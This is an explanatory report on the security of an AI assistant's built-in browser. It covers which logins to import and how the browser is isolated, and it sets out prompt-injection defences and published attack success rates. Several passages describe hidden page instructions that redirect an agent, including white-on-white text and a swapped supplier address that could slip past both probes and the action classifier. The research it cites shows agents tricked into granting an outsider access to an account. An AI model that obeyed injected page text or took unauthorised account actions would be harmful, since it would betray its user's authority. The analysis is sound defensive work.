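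The password manager 1Password offers another way to sign Claude in, but apparently not in the built-in browser. 1Password for Claude launched on 16 July 2026 (MacRumors, *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*, 2026), about six weeks before Cowork had its own browser. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* lists the Claude in Chrome extension as a requirement. 1Password also requires its own browser extension, and the two extensions must communicate for a login to work.

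Those instructions date from July and August, so support for the built-in browser could have come later. But Anthropic's late-November article on the built-in browser mentions only signing in directly and importing cookies. A 1Password customer can still copy a password from the 1Password app and paste it into the login page in Claude's panel.

In Chrome on a Mac, 1Password for Claude works as follows:

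1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login, sometimes with a short reason.
2. The 1Password app shows the user which login it would use. The user approves it, chooses another or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the details and submits them.
4. Claude continues on the signed-in page. It knows which login 1Password used but doesn't see the password or the one-time code.

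If the site rejects the login, 1Password clears the form before Claude looks at the page again. 1Password fills in a login only on pages that match the website saved with it, which should help protect against imitation login pages. The feature doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device or in a password manager. It also may not work with buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

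When Anthropic and MacRumors say that access ends with the task, they are referring to the login details in 1Password, which 1Password's browser extension holds for at most nine hours. The website has its own session, and Chrome may stay signed in for much longer. 1Password acknowledges this limit in its description of the security design. Once Claude has signed in, 1Password's guarantees no longer apply, and what Claude does on the site depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

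### An example: five accounts

In a hypothetical example, an office manager uses Chrome on a Mac and wants Claude to collect invoices from a packaging supplier's portal and visitor numbers from a web analytics dashboard each month. Chrome is also signed in to the manager's work email, the company's bank and the company's single sign-on page, which opens 14 company services, including payroll.

The import list shows all five accounts, and all five start selected. The manager needs only two of them for this job and decides as follows:

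| Account | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier portal | Sign in by hand with a view-only login | The manager's usual login can also place orders |
| Analytics dashboard | Import the cookie | The account only shows visitor numbers and can't change the website |
| Work email | Leave out, and use a connector if Claude needs a message | A mailbox holds other people's data and receives password-reset links |
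| Bank | Leave out, and download any statement by hand | Claude could see balances and perhaps start a payment |
| Single sign-on | Leave out | One login could open 14 services |

The manager therefore unchecks four of the five boxes and imports one cookie. Leaving them all checked would have given Claude's browser the administrator's logins for the supplier, the mailbox, the bank and possibly the payroll system, though the task was only a report on invoices and visitor numbers. On Windows, the manager would have to sign in to the dashboard by hand, but the other decisions would be the same.

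Email logins deserve extra caution because many sites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent to their mailbox. Access to the mailbox can therefore lead to accounts that the manager never imported. A mail connector can still give Claude access to private messages, but the manager can limit its tools, for example by allowing Claude to search for an invoice but not to send email.

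Single sign-on can give Claude access to even more sites. When an employee who has already logged in on the company's sign-in page visits the payroll system, the system checks with that page and often lets them in without another password. It would do the same for Claude's browser if that browser held the single sign-on cookie. Some services require an extra check, but the manager may not know which ones.

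If the dashboard depends on single sign-on, leaving single sign-on out means Claude has access only until the imported dashboard cookie expires, perhaps after a week. The dashboard then sends Claude to the company's sign-in page. The manager could sign in there by hand for that one task, but would afterwards need to sign out of both the sign-in page and the dashboard, because signing out of the dashboard alone can leave the other 13 services open. For a job that repeats every month, it would be better to ask the IT department for an account that opens only the dashboard.

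## What the separation from the user's own browser protects

The office manager could keep the bank and the mailbox away from Claude because the built-in browser doesn't share logins with Chrome. Anthropic describes the browser as Claude's own, and Voorhees calls it isolated from everyday browsing. It is isolated in the sense that it is a separate program with its own cookies and history, but it still runs on the user's computer.

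### What "isolated" means here

A browser keeps its cookies, history and saved passwords in a profile. Chrome can hold several profiles, such as one for work and one for home, and logging in to a site in one doesn't log the user in to it in the other. A separate browser program also has its own tabs and extensions. A browser on a different computer has no direct access to the user's files or network.

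| Kind of separation | What it keeps away from Claude's browser | Does the built-in browser have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Own store of cookies and history | The user's logins, history and saved passwords | Yes, until the user imports cookies |
| Different program | Tabs and extensions in the user's own browser | Yes, it is part of the Claude desktop app |
| Different computer | The user's device and network | No, it runs on the user's computer |

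Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's browser says it uses "a clean browser profile" with none of the user's saved logins or history. Anthropic is less explicit about Cowork's browser, saying only that it is separate from the user's own and that Claude doesn't see the user's logins unless the user imports them. In practice, the separation should be much the same.

The browser runs on the user's own network, even when the session runs in the cloud. It may therefore be able to open a company page that needs no password inside the office, or the settings page of a home router. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Anthropic creates a temporary environment on its servers for each cloud session and destroys it when the session ends. The browser is outside that environment and keeps its logins, so eWeek's description of the browser as "disposable" fits the environment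 better.

GadgetBond's *Claude Cowork just got its own browser* (2026) calls the browser a "dedicated Chromium browser", meaning it uses the open-source code behind Chrome. Anthropic's launch post and help articles on the browser don't name an engine or mention a sandbox, which is a barrier that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The closest first-hand statement is about Claude Code's browser, which Anthropic's developer account on X described as "sandboxed and configurable", according to Hall in *Anthropic highlights Claude Code’s in-app browser on the desktop*. The post, as Hall quotes it, doesn't explain what the sandbox covers.

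Cowork's browser could plausibly be Chromium, because That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* describes the Mac version of the Claude desktop app as based on Electron, a framework that includes Chromium. A normal browser sandbox would help stop a page's code from reaching the rest of the computer, but it wouldn't stop Claude from misusing an account if text on a page misled it.

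Cowork has another barrier around the code that Claude writes and runs. In sessions that run on the user's computer, this barrier is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that such sessions could reach Mac files outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine is separate from the barrier between Claude's browser and the user's, although The Next Web mentioned the problem in its article on the built-in browser.

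### What the separation takes out of Claude's reach

Most importantly, the separation protects accounts where the user is already signed in. If a hostile page misled an agent in the user's everyday Chrome, the agent could send email or change an order without a password. In a built-in browser where the user hasn't signed in to anything, the same attempt would end at a login page.

The separation also keeps saved passwords away from Claude. Chrome can fill in a saved password when a login page appears, which may let an agent into accounts where the user isn't signed in. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent running as an extension can also use permissions the user has given to websites, such as camera access for video calls. A new browser starts without those permissions.

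Claude can't see the user's open tabs or bookmarks from the built-in browser, which protects privacy even when nobody is attacking. Bookmarks may reveal a health condition or a job search, and an open tab may show a colleague's salary. The separation also prevents some accidents, such as Claude losing a half-finished form in the user's Chrome tab by going to another page.

Researchers reported in 2026 that other extensions could misuse Claude in Chrome, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. Extensions in the user's Chrome don't run in the built-in browser, so they shouldn't be able to misuse Claude there in the same way.

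### What Claude can still reach

Anthropic says the harm from a task that goes wrong depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and is allowed to do. An empty browser limits both, but a Cowork task often has access to much more than a browser.

Claude can use any account the user has signed in to inside the panel and read whatever it shows. The built-in browser also doesn't separate one site from another for Claude. The same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent can read a customer's address on one site and type it into another, as a person could. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) concludes that the policy isn't enough to prevent such transfers when they are unauthorised. A user who opens a supplier's portal and an unfamiliar shop in one task is therefore relying on Claude not to carry information between them.

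Using a separate browser doesn't protect files and connectors, which are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the browser. Suppose someone connects a folder of contracts to Cowork and asks Claude to compare printer prices in a built-in browser with no logins. A hostile page couldn't use any of the person's accounts through that browser, but it might mislead Claude into copying part of a contract into a contact form. Anthropic's other defences might stop this.

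A cloud session can open only folders the user has connected, so it is safer to leave a folder of contracts unconnected when Claude is researching unfamiliar sites. Anthropic keeps the access tokens for connectors, which work much like login cookies, out of the environment where Claude runs code. That makes the tokens harder to steal, but Claude can still use a connector to search a mailbox or send a message if the user has allowed it.

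Claude can also do harm on public sites without signing in. Many sites accept bookings, requests for quotes or complaints from anyone who fills in a form. If Claude uses a supplier's form to send a cancellation request in the company's name, the supplier may act on it.

Shapira and colleagues described nine kinds of harm that a hostile page could cause when an agent is using the browser, and worked out which browser set-ups were vulnerable to each. The table groups their results.

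| Harm | Extension in the user's browser | Clean browser on the user's computer | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the camera or microphone | Yes, where a site already has permission | No | No |
| Reading private account data, taking over logins, or acting as the user | Yes | If signed in | If signed in |
| Reading files on the computer | If the user has allowed it | Often | No |
| Stopping the task, repeating it endlessly, diverting the agent to another site, or giving a false answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

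Claude's built-in browser is closest to the clean browser on the user's computer. The harms in the last row need no login, so a clean browser doesn't protect against them. False answers may be the most important of these for office work. For example, a shop could hide text on its page that leads Claude to misreport a competitor's price.

The row on files may not apply to Claude's browser. To test a clean browser, Shapira and colleagues used Browser Use, an open-source tool that could open files on the computer. It's unclear from Anthropic's help articles whether the built-in browser can do that. The study covered only four agents, so the table is based more on how each set-up works than on broad testing.

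### Screenshots and the copies Anthropic can keep

Claude takes screenshots to see a page and decide what to do next, and these can include details unrelated to the task. A screenshot of an invoice list might also show the company's bank details or a message from a colleague. In a cloud session, the screenshots leave the user's computer because Anthropic processes the session's work on its own servers.

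The built-in browser reduces what can end up in a screenshot, since the user's everyday tabs aren't in it. With the Chrome extension, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the side panel, so Anthropic advises against opening the panel on a page that shows sensitive information. Users of the built-in browser need to take similar care with pages they open in Claude's panel. Links in the Cowork conversation open there too, so it would be better to view a sensitive document, such as a payslip, in another browser.

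The automated check that reviews Claude's actions can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may also keep a copy outside the conversation, in its record of that check. Anthropic tells administrators that this applies to both browsers. Its help articles on browser use don't say how long it keeps the copy or whether deleting the conversation removes it, so the copy might remain after deletion.

Switching to Manual mode isn't a reliable way to avoid these copies. Anthropic links them to Auto mode's screening in its safety guide for the extension, but tells administrators that safety checks run on every action. It is more reliable to keep sensitive information off the page, for instance by using a login that doesn't show bank details.

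### The same misled task in four set-ups

Suppose the office manager from the earlier example asks Claude to compare prices on unfamiliar websites, and one site contains a hidden instruction that gets past all of Claude's defences. The possible damage depends on which logins the browser holds. In the second set-up below, the manager has signed in only to the analytics dashboard and the supplier's portal, with the view-only login.

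| Set-up | Accounts open to Claude | What else the browser holds | Possible damage through the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, everyday profile | All five, plus 14 services through single sign-on | Open tabs, bookmarks, saved passwords and other extensions | Emails sent as the manager, orders, and perhaps payments or payroll changes |
| Claude in Chrome, separate profile | Supplier portal (view-only) and dashboard | Only what the manager has added to that profile | Exposure of invoices and visitor numbers |
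| Built-in browser, no logins | None | Nothing from the manager's Chrome | False prices, or an unwanted form on a public site |
| Built-in browser, all logins imported | All five, plus 14 services through single sign-on | Imported cookies and site data | Nearly the same as in the everyday Chrome profile |

Claude could also misuse any folders or connectors available to the task, whichever browser the manager chose.

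Importing every login removes most of the benefit of the separate browser. Claude still wouldn't have the manager's saved passwords, so a site that asks for the password again before a payment might stop it. The bank's cookie might also have expired by the time Claude reached the hostile page. But neither would protect the mailbox, where an attacker could use Claude to read private messages and find password-reset links.

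eWeek argued at launch that the new browser changed the permission model, because users would choose site by site which accounts to give Claude. That was a fairer description in August than it is now that every site starts selected. A manager who accepts the defaults goes from a browser with no logins to one with all of them in a single import.

A separate Chrome profile can provide much the same protection as the built-in browser. If each held only the manager's view-only supplier login and the dashboard login, a misled task could do about the same damage in either. Anthropic recommends that people who use the extension run it in a separate profile without access to accounts such as banking or healthcare. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that the profile should have no unlocked personal password manager and no unrelated tabs, and that downloads should go to a controlled folder.

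The handbook also warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate accounts if the extension and the logins are still available in it. A new profile could have a similar problem if the manager signs in with their usual Google account and turns on sync, because Chrome may then copy their saved passwords and extensions into it. The built-in browser is easier to keep separate because it starts empty.

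### Research on limiting an agent inside a signed-in account

An empty browser doesn't help with tasks that require an account, such as downloading invoices. Defences that try to detect hostile instructions make attacks less likely to succeed, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable when an agent has access to email or banking. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit what an agent can do after it signs in.

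In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether a web page could lead an agent to give an outsider access to the user's account. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a short note on that page led the agent to approve another app's request for access. In the other, the agent set up a connection that would send the account's billing events to an outside address. Hossen ran two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the open-source Browser Use framework. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs. It happened in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the hostile one.

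Hossen compares the agent to a "confused deputy", an older term in computer security for a program that has authority from one party and takes its instructions from another. The agent has the user's authority through the signed-in session, but takes instructions from the page about what to approve. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's request could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

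A check on the website's server worked much better. Before the agent started, the server received a list of exactly what the task allowed, and it rejected any approval that wasn't on the list. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent still tried the unauthorised action and the server rejected it. The action went through in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

These results don't show how often the same attack would work in Claude's built-in browser, because Hossen used a different framework without Anthropic's safeguards. The test set-up also treated every request to its websites as coming from a signed-in user. The server check is promising, but it depends on websites accepting a list of permitted actions for each task.

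In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that blocking an agent from going directly to a site wasn't enough, because it could reach the same site through a search engine. Their system instead works in the browser and checks the requests sent to websites. It can be hard to tell what a click at certain coordinates will do, but the request that follows might clearly be an order or a deletion.

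The website has to publish a list that links its requests to actions, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. A language model then selects the smallest set of permissions the user's task needs, and the user confirms it. For a shopping task, ceLLMate could allow Claude to place an order only if the total is $50 or less.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a service for managing software projects. They wrote 12 scripts that behaved like an agent already under an attacker's control. The user's task was only to comment on or upvote an issue, but the scripts attempted actions such as deleting a project or stealing an access key. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It also slowed page navigation by 7.25% to 15%, which added one to two seconds to a test that normally took about 14.

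Choosing the right permissions was harder than blocking the scripts. The three language models in the test selected the correct set in at least 94% of tasks in every category. For shopping tasks that also required a specific value, such as a spending limit, they got both the permissions and the value right in 81% to 97% of cases. The user's confirmation matters because a wrong spending limit could let through an order the user didn't want.

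ceLLMate also can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the task allows. If Claude has permission to comment on an issue, it could still put private information in the comment. None of the 12 scripted attacks tested this, because each needed an action outside the permitted set.

Another approach is to give the agent its own login. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a test website where users decide what data each of their agents can access. The agent proves its identity with a temporary key from a separate service, and the website checks every request for data against the user's settings. Every login with the correct key succeeded, and every login with an invalid key failed. These results show that the login worked, but not that an agent would use its permitted data safely.

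Anthropic doesn't describe any of these systems as part of the built-in browser. But the office manager can get some of the same protection by using the view-only login for the supplier's portal. If instructions on a malicious page lead Claude to try to place an order there, the supplier's server should reject it.

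## Defences against hostile web pages and how they tested

A view-only login limits the damage once a page has misled Claude. Anthropic has also built defences meant to stop pages from misleading it, and publishes figures on how often they fail. The figures range from zero to over 60%, mostly because the tests differ in their attacks, the safeguards switched on and what counts as one attack.

### How a page can redirect an agent

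Suppose someone asks Claude to find three vegetable lasagne recipes and combine the ingredients into a shopping list. One recipe site has a line of white text on a white background telling AI assistants to begin every shopping list with a poem about aubergines. A human visitor won't see this line, but Claude may read it along with the rest of the page and follow the instruction.

This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as text in the same conversation. The software can label which part came from the user, but the model still has to recognise that a sentence on a recipe page is information and not an order, and it can get that wrong.

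A separate browser doesn't help with this, because it loads the same page with the same white line. It only affects what Claude can reach afterwards.

Avoiding dubious sites is only a partial defence. Anthropic pointed out in November 2025 that hostile text can also arrive in an advertisement or an embedded document, and a respectable shop may publish unchecked customer reviews. An attacker also doesn't need to choose a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

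### The defences, in the order they act

The first defence is training, which happens long before the user gives Claude a task. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, showing Claude simulated web pages that contain hostile instructions and rewarding it for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. Anthropic takes the attacks from a growing library, built from its own automated attackers, outside specialists and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to help train later models. Training probably helps least against tricks unlike any in the library, because somebody has to find an attack before Anthropic can add it.

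The next defence blocks adult and pirate sites when Claude tries to open them. Anthropic says it has probably missed some of these sites. The block wouldn't stop Claude from opening the lasagne page, because a hacked or dishonest recipe site belongs to neither category.

When Claude reads a web page, the contents come back as a "tool result", which probes scan before Claude acts on it. Anthropic describes the probes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, so they work from patterns inside the model as it processes the page rather than from a list of forbidden phrases. If a probe detects a likely attack, the text stays in place, but Claude gets a warning to treat it with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. Claude could still make the wrong decision after the warning.

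Before Claude opens a new site or types into a page, the action classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. If the white text told Claude to enter the user's address in a newsletter form, the classifier could block that action because the user asked only for recipes. It probably wouldn't stop the poem, because Claude doesn't click or type on a website when it writes an answer. It would probably miss a false price in a supplier comparison for the same reason.

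Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the probes and the classifier separately, because the probes check incoming content and the classifier checks outgoing actions. That is a good reason to have both, but some attacks could be hard for either to catch. Suppose a user asks Claude to send an order form to the address on a supplier's page, and an attacker has changed the address. The probes might miss the change because the text looks like ordinary contact details, and the classifier might allow the action because the user asked Claude to send the form.

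Stricter detection also flags more harmless pages and interrupts more legitimate work. In May 2026 Anthropic accepted slightly weaker protection in a coding test for Claude Opus 4.8 than for its predecessor, because it thought the new balance between security and false alarms was better. It didn't publish a false-alarm rate for browser use.

### The September 2026 browser test

Anthropic publishes most of its results in system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany its models. The card for Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026, six days after the built-in browser. Its browser test used 110 simulated web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training. Each contained an attack from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic chose environments where Claude would always encounter the attack, in a screenshot or while reading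 the page.

Claude ran in the same software that runs it in Cowork, and each attack had 10 attempts. A program then checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
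| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with Auto mode, which combines the probes with the action classifier. Cowork runs the probes in every mode, so its users never use the models without safeguards. Anthropic turned the safeguards off in testing to see how well the models resist attacks on their own.

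The test didn't cover the intermediate set-up, which has probes but no classifier. Users in Skip mode can't assume that the zero applies to them. Nor can users in Manual mode, where much depends on whether they notice a bad request before approving it.

Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was harder to mislead than the most capable model, Fable 5.1. Fable has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came in attempts where this switch had happened, and 20 of those worked against Opus 4.8. The one attack that beat Auto mode, in the test of Fable 5, also succeeded after a switch to Opus 4.8. A user who selects the newest model can therefore have part of a task handled by an older model that is easier to mislead.

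Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classed them all as low-severity, but didn't describe them. It is therefore hard to tell how many resembled the aubergine poem and how many would have bothered a real user.

Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection. The results in that section, rather than those above, are the right guide to Fable 5.2.

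### Earlier tests, from the pilot to August 2026

When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, it tested 123 cases across 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) reports that new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions hidden in form fields.

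By November 2025, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or the classifier, so it retired the evaluation and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Those succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5 with no added safeguards. With both probes and the classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

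Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 against the new attacks, using the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025, and 16.7% of the attacks succeeded. In that November's test, 1.4% had succeeded against the same model. Some test details differed, including how long the model could reason before acting, but the main difference was the attacks. The 1.4% result therefore greatly understated the risk from attacks that professionals found within the following year.

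The August percentages count only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes navigates a site without encountering the hostile text, and counting that as resisting an attack would be misleading. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models did, but those it encountered succeeded at the highest rate.

### Why the figures for one model differ

Results for a single model can vary widely, as they do for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published some of its results in May 2026, in the Opus 4.8 system card, and others in July, in the Opus 5 system card. All come from tests with 129 environments and 10 attempts in each.

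| Figure for Opus 4.8 | What it measures | Safeguards |
|---:|---|---|
| 62.8% | Scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded | None |
| 31.5% | Attempts that succeeded | None |
| 17.8% | Attempts that succeeded, with extended thinking off | None |
| 0.5% | Attempts that succeeded | Those in use in May |
| 0.08% | Attempts that succeeded | Auto mode in July |

The first two rows describe the same runs. An attack that works once in 10 tries counts as a full failure in the first row and as a tenth of a failure in the second. The third row is surprising because giving the model time to reason made it easier to mislead. Reasoning made Opus 5 slightly harder to mislead.

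The fall from 0.5% to 0.08% probably came from adding the action classifier. Anthropic didn't list the safeguards behind the May figure, though its description that month mentioned probes but not a classifier.

Anthropic's safety guide for the Chrome extension claims an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 without naming the test. The figure probably comes from the July result of one success in 1,290 attempts (0.0775%). But Anthropic says the test "combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds more like the automated attacker of 2025. The guide gives no figure for any later model, so it is a poor source for current performance.

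Fable 5's two results, 0.3% in August and 0.09% in September, don't match either. The September test had 110 environments instead of 129, and it included the switches to older models. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may not mean much, because the September figure is a single success and 0.3% of a test that size would be three or four.

### What a small percentage means over many attacks

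An attack success rate describes a single attack. The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number that reach Claude. If attacks are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to two of Anthropic's August figures.

| Attacks that reach Claude | At 0.3% each (Fable 5, with safeguards) | At 3.8% each (Opus 5, without) |
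|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 6% | 54% |
| 100 | 26% | 98% |

The first column counts attacks, not pages. Most web pages contain no hidden instructions. If one page in 1,000 contained them (an invented figure), Claude would open about 20,000 pages to meet 20 attacks. Anthropic's tests can't show how common attacks are on the real web, because every test environment contains an attack.

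The true success rate may be above zero even if no attack succeeds in a test. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,000 independent attacks would all fail. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. For the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 with Auto mode, the limit is about 0.27%.

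Even that is probably too generous, because the 1,100 attempts weren't independent. They were 110 attack scenarios tried 10 times each, and all 29 successes without safeguards came from 10 of those scenarios, where the attacks worked 29% of the time on average. If each scenario counts as a single trial, zero successes in 110 with safeguards is compatible with attacks getting through in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios.

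The clustering affects the table above too. Twenty copies of an attack that Claude always resists would all fail, so the 54% would be too high. But an attacker can test many versions in private and publish only the one that works. The average success rate across all attacks is then far too low an estimate of the risk to a user who visits that page.

Attackers can also adapt their methods to a defence. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its September browser test has this weakness to some degree, because the red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer ones. A newer model that resists these attacks may have other weaknesses that the red-teamers weren't looking for.

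In a coding test in the same system card, a stronger attacker succeeded far more often. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a second one for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without probes, the success rate rose from 2.7% with the first attacker to 90.9% with the second. With probes, it rose from 0.4% to 18.2%.

Those numbers don't carry over directly to browsing. The attacker had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, and the test didn't include the action classifier. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for attacks on one company's internal system but weaker for Cowork, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

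### Tests of the built-in browser and tests by outsiders

None of these published results mentions the built-in browser by name. The May and July tests came before its release. The September test covered "products that use browser capabilities", such as Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, but Anthropic didn't specify which browser Claude used.

The results are still relevant because the built-in browser uses the same models, and Cowork runs the same probes whichever browser Claude works in. There is no obvious reason why Claude would be much easier to mislead in the built-in browser. But attacks could work more or less often there if the two browsers pass pages to Claude differently, for instance in how they treat invisible text. Only a test of the built-in browser would show whether this happens.

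The closest thing to an outside test of browsing was a one-week competition that Gray Swan ran with Anthropic, with results in May 2026. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking models whose names they didn't know. Four of the 12 scenarios involved a browser. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was harder to mislead than comparable models from other companies, but easier to mislead than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The Claude models ran without probes or other product safeguards, so the competition did not test Cowork itself. In July, Anthropic was still setting up a similar competition for Opus 5.

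Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, developed with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre for AI standards. The version in Anthropic's September card contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. It covers coding, the use of software tools and control of a computer screen, but has no separate category for browsers. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

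Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% in the screen-control scenarios, which are the most like browsing. The Claude models again ran without probes, so the result of the comparison isn't due to Anthropic's extra safeguards.

This benchmark also changes over time. In July, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In September, it reported 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks. The September runs also included switches to older models. An outside test is more convincing than a company's own, but its results also depend on when it was run.

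### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The software developer Simon Willison objected to Claude for Chrome on the day the pilot began, calling 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He could hardly imagine it being a good idea to release such a tool without completely reliable protection, and he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks.

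Willison credited Anthropic with the most "open-eyed" approach he had seen, because most of its announcement was about the dangers. Anthropic largely accepted the premise of his first argument. In November 2025, when its best figure was 1.4%, it wrote that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It disagreed with him about what to do next. It improved the defences while widening access, and by August 2026 was confident enough in them for a general release.

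In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", though quoting Cherny doesn't mean that Willison has dropped his objection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made a stronger claim in its headline, based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That result depended on Auto mode, and without safeguards the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

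Another criticism is that the defences depend on safeguards outside the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, acknowledges that Anthropic was open about Opus 4.8 being less robust than Opus 4.7, but questions whether safeguards close the gap, since they are a patch applied when the model goes into a product. When Claude controlled a whole computer screen and the attacker had 200 attempts, safeguards made no clear difference to the share of scenarios where Opus 4.8 failed, but in the browser test they made a very large difference. They mattered even more for Mythos 5, whose failure rate fell from 29.7% without safeguards to zero with Auto mode. Cowork includes these safeguards, so the results with them are the relevant ones for its users, but much of their protection therefore depends on the probes and classifier working properly.

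Willison's first argument still holds despite the better numbers, because no finite test can prove that protection is perfect. But little software meets that standard, including the email programs that deliver ordinary phishing messages. A better standard is the damage that one successful attack could do. By that standard, a failure rate of 0.3% per attack seems tolerable for a task with no logins, private files or connectors, but not for one with access to a company's mailbox and payroll. Anthropic's position is closer to this than its test results might suggest, since it still warns that "the risk is not zero" and advises against using the browser for sensitive accounts.

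Anthropic has partly answered the second argument by relying less on users. In the pilot, users had to approve high-risk actions themselves, and people who approve many requests may stop reading them. Auto mode gives most of those decisions to the action classifier. But users still choose which accounts Claude's browser is signed in to, and they can easily accept the cookie import's defaults without reading the list.

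## Managing the browser in an organisation

On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can decide for everyone which browsers Claude may use, whether staff can import cookies, and which sites Claude may open. Several of the settings have moved or changed since the launch, so an owner who last looked in August should check them again.

### Whether to allow either browser

An owner can turn the built-in browser and Claude in Chrome on or off separately. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) advises most companies to turn Cowork on but keep both browsers off, or limit them to five to ten trusted sites. Staff can then still use Claude for documents, research and data analysis without the risks of letting it act on websites. Harmonic sells help with securing Cowork, so it has an interest in stressing the dangers, but Anthropic also warns that its safeguards can't eliminate prompt injection.

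A company might allow a browser because Claude can't do some work without one. If a supplier's portal has no connector and the company blocks both browsers, somebody has to keep downloading the invoices by hand. An impatient employee might also switch to a personal Claude account on a work computer, and the company's settings don't apply to that account. Harmonic warns that employees can get around the admin settings unless the company also restricts which accounts they can use.

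Blocking both makes sense for a company that has no specific use for the browser. A company that does have one can allow the browser only on the few sites it needs. This leaves attackers fewer pages on which to hide instructions, and gives Claude fewer places to send information if it is misled.

For work that staff hand off, the built-in browser is usually safer than Claude in Chrome because it starts without their logins. But Claude in Chrome is easier to limit to one team. Enterprise owners can grant it to particular roles, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. The built-in browser isn't among the 19 role permissions that Harmonic listed in September, so an owner who wants to limit it to one team has to restrict Cowork itself to that team.

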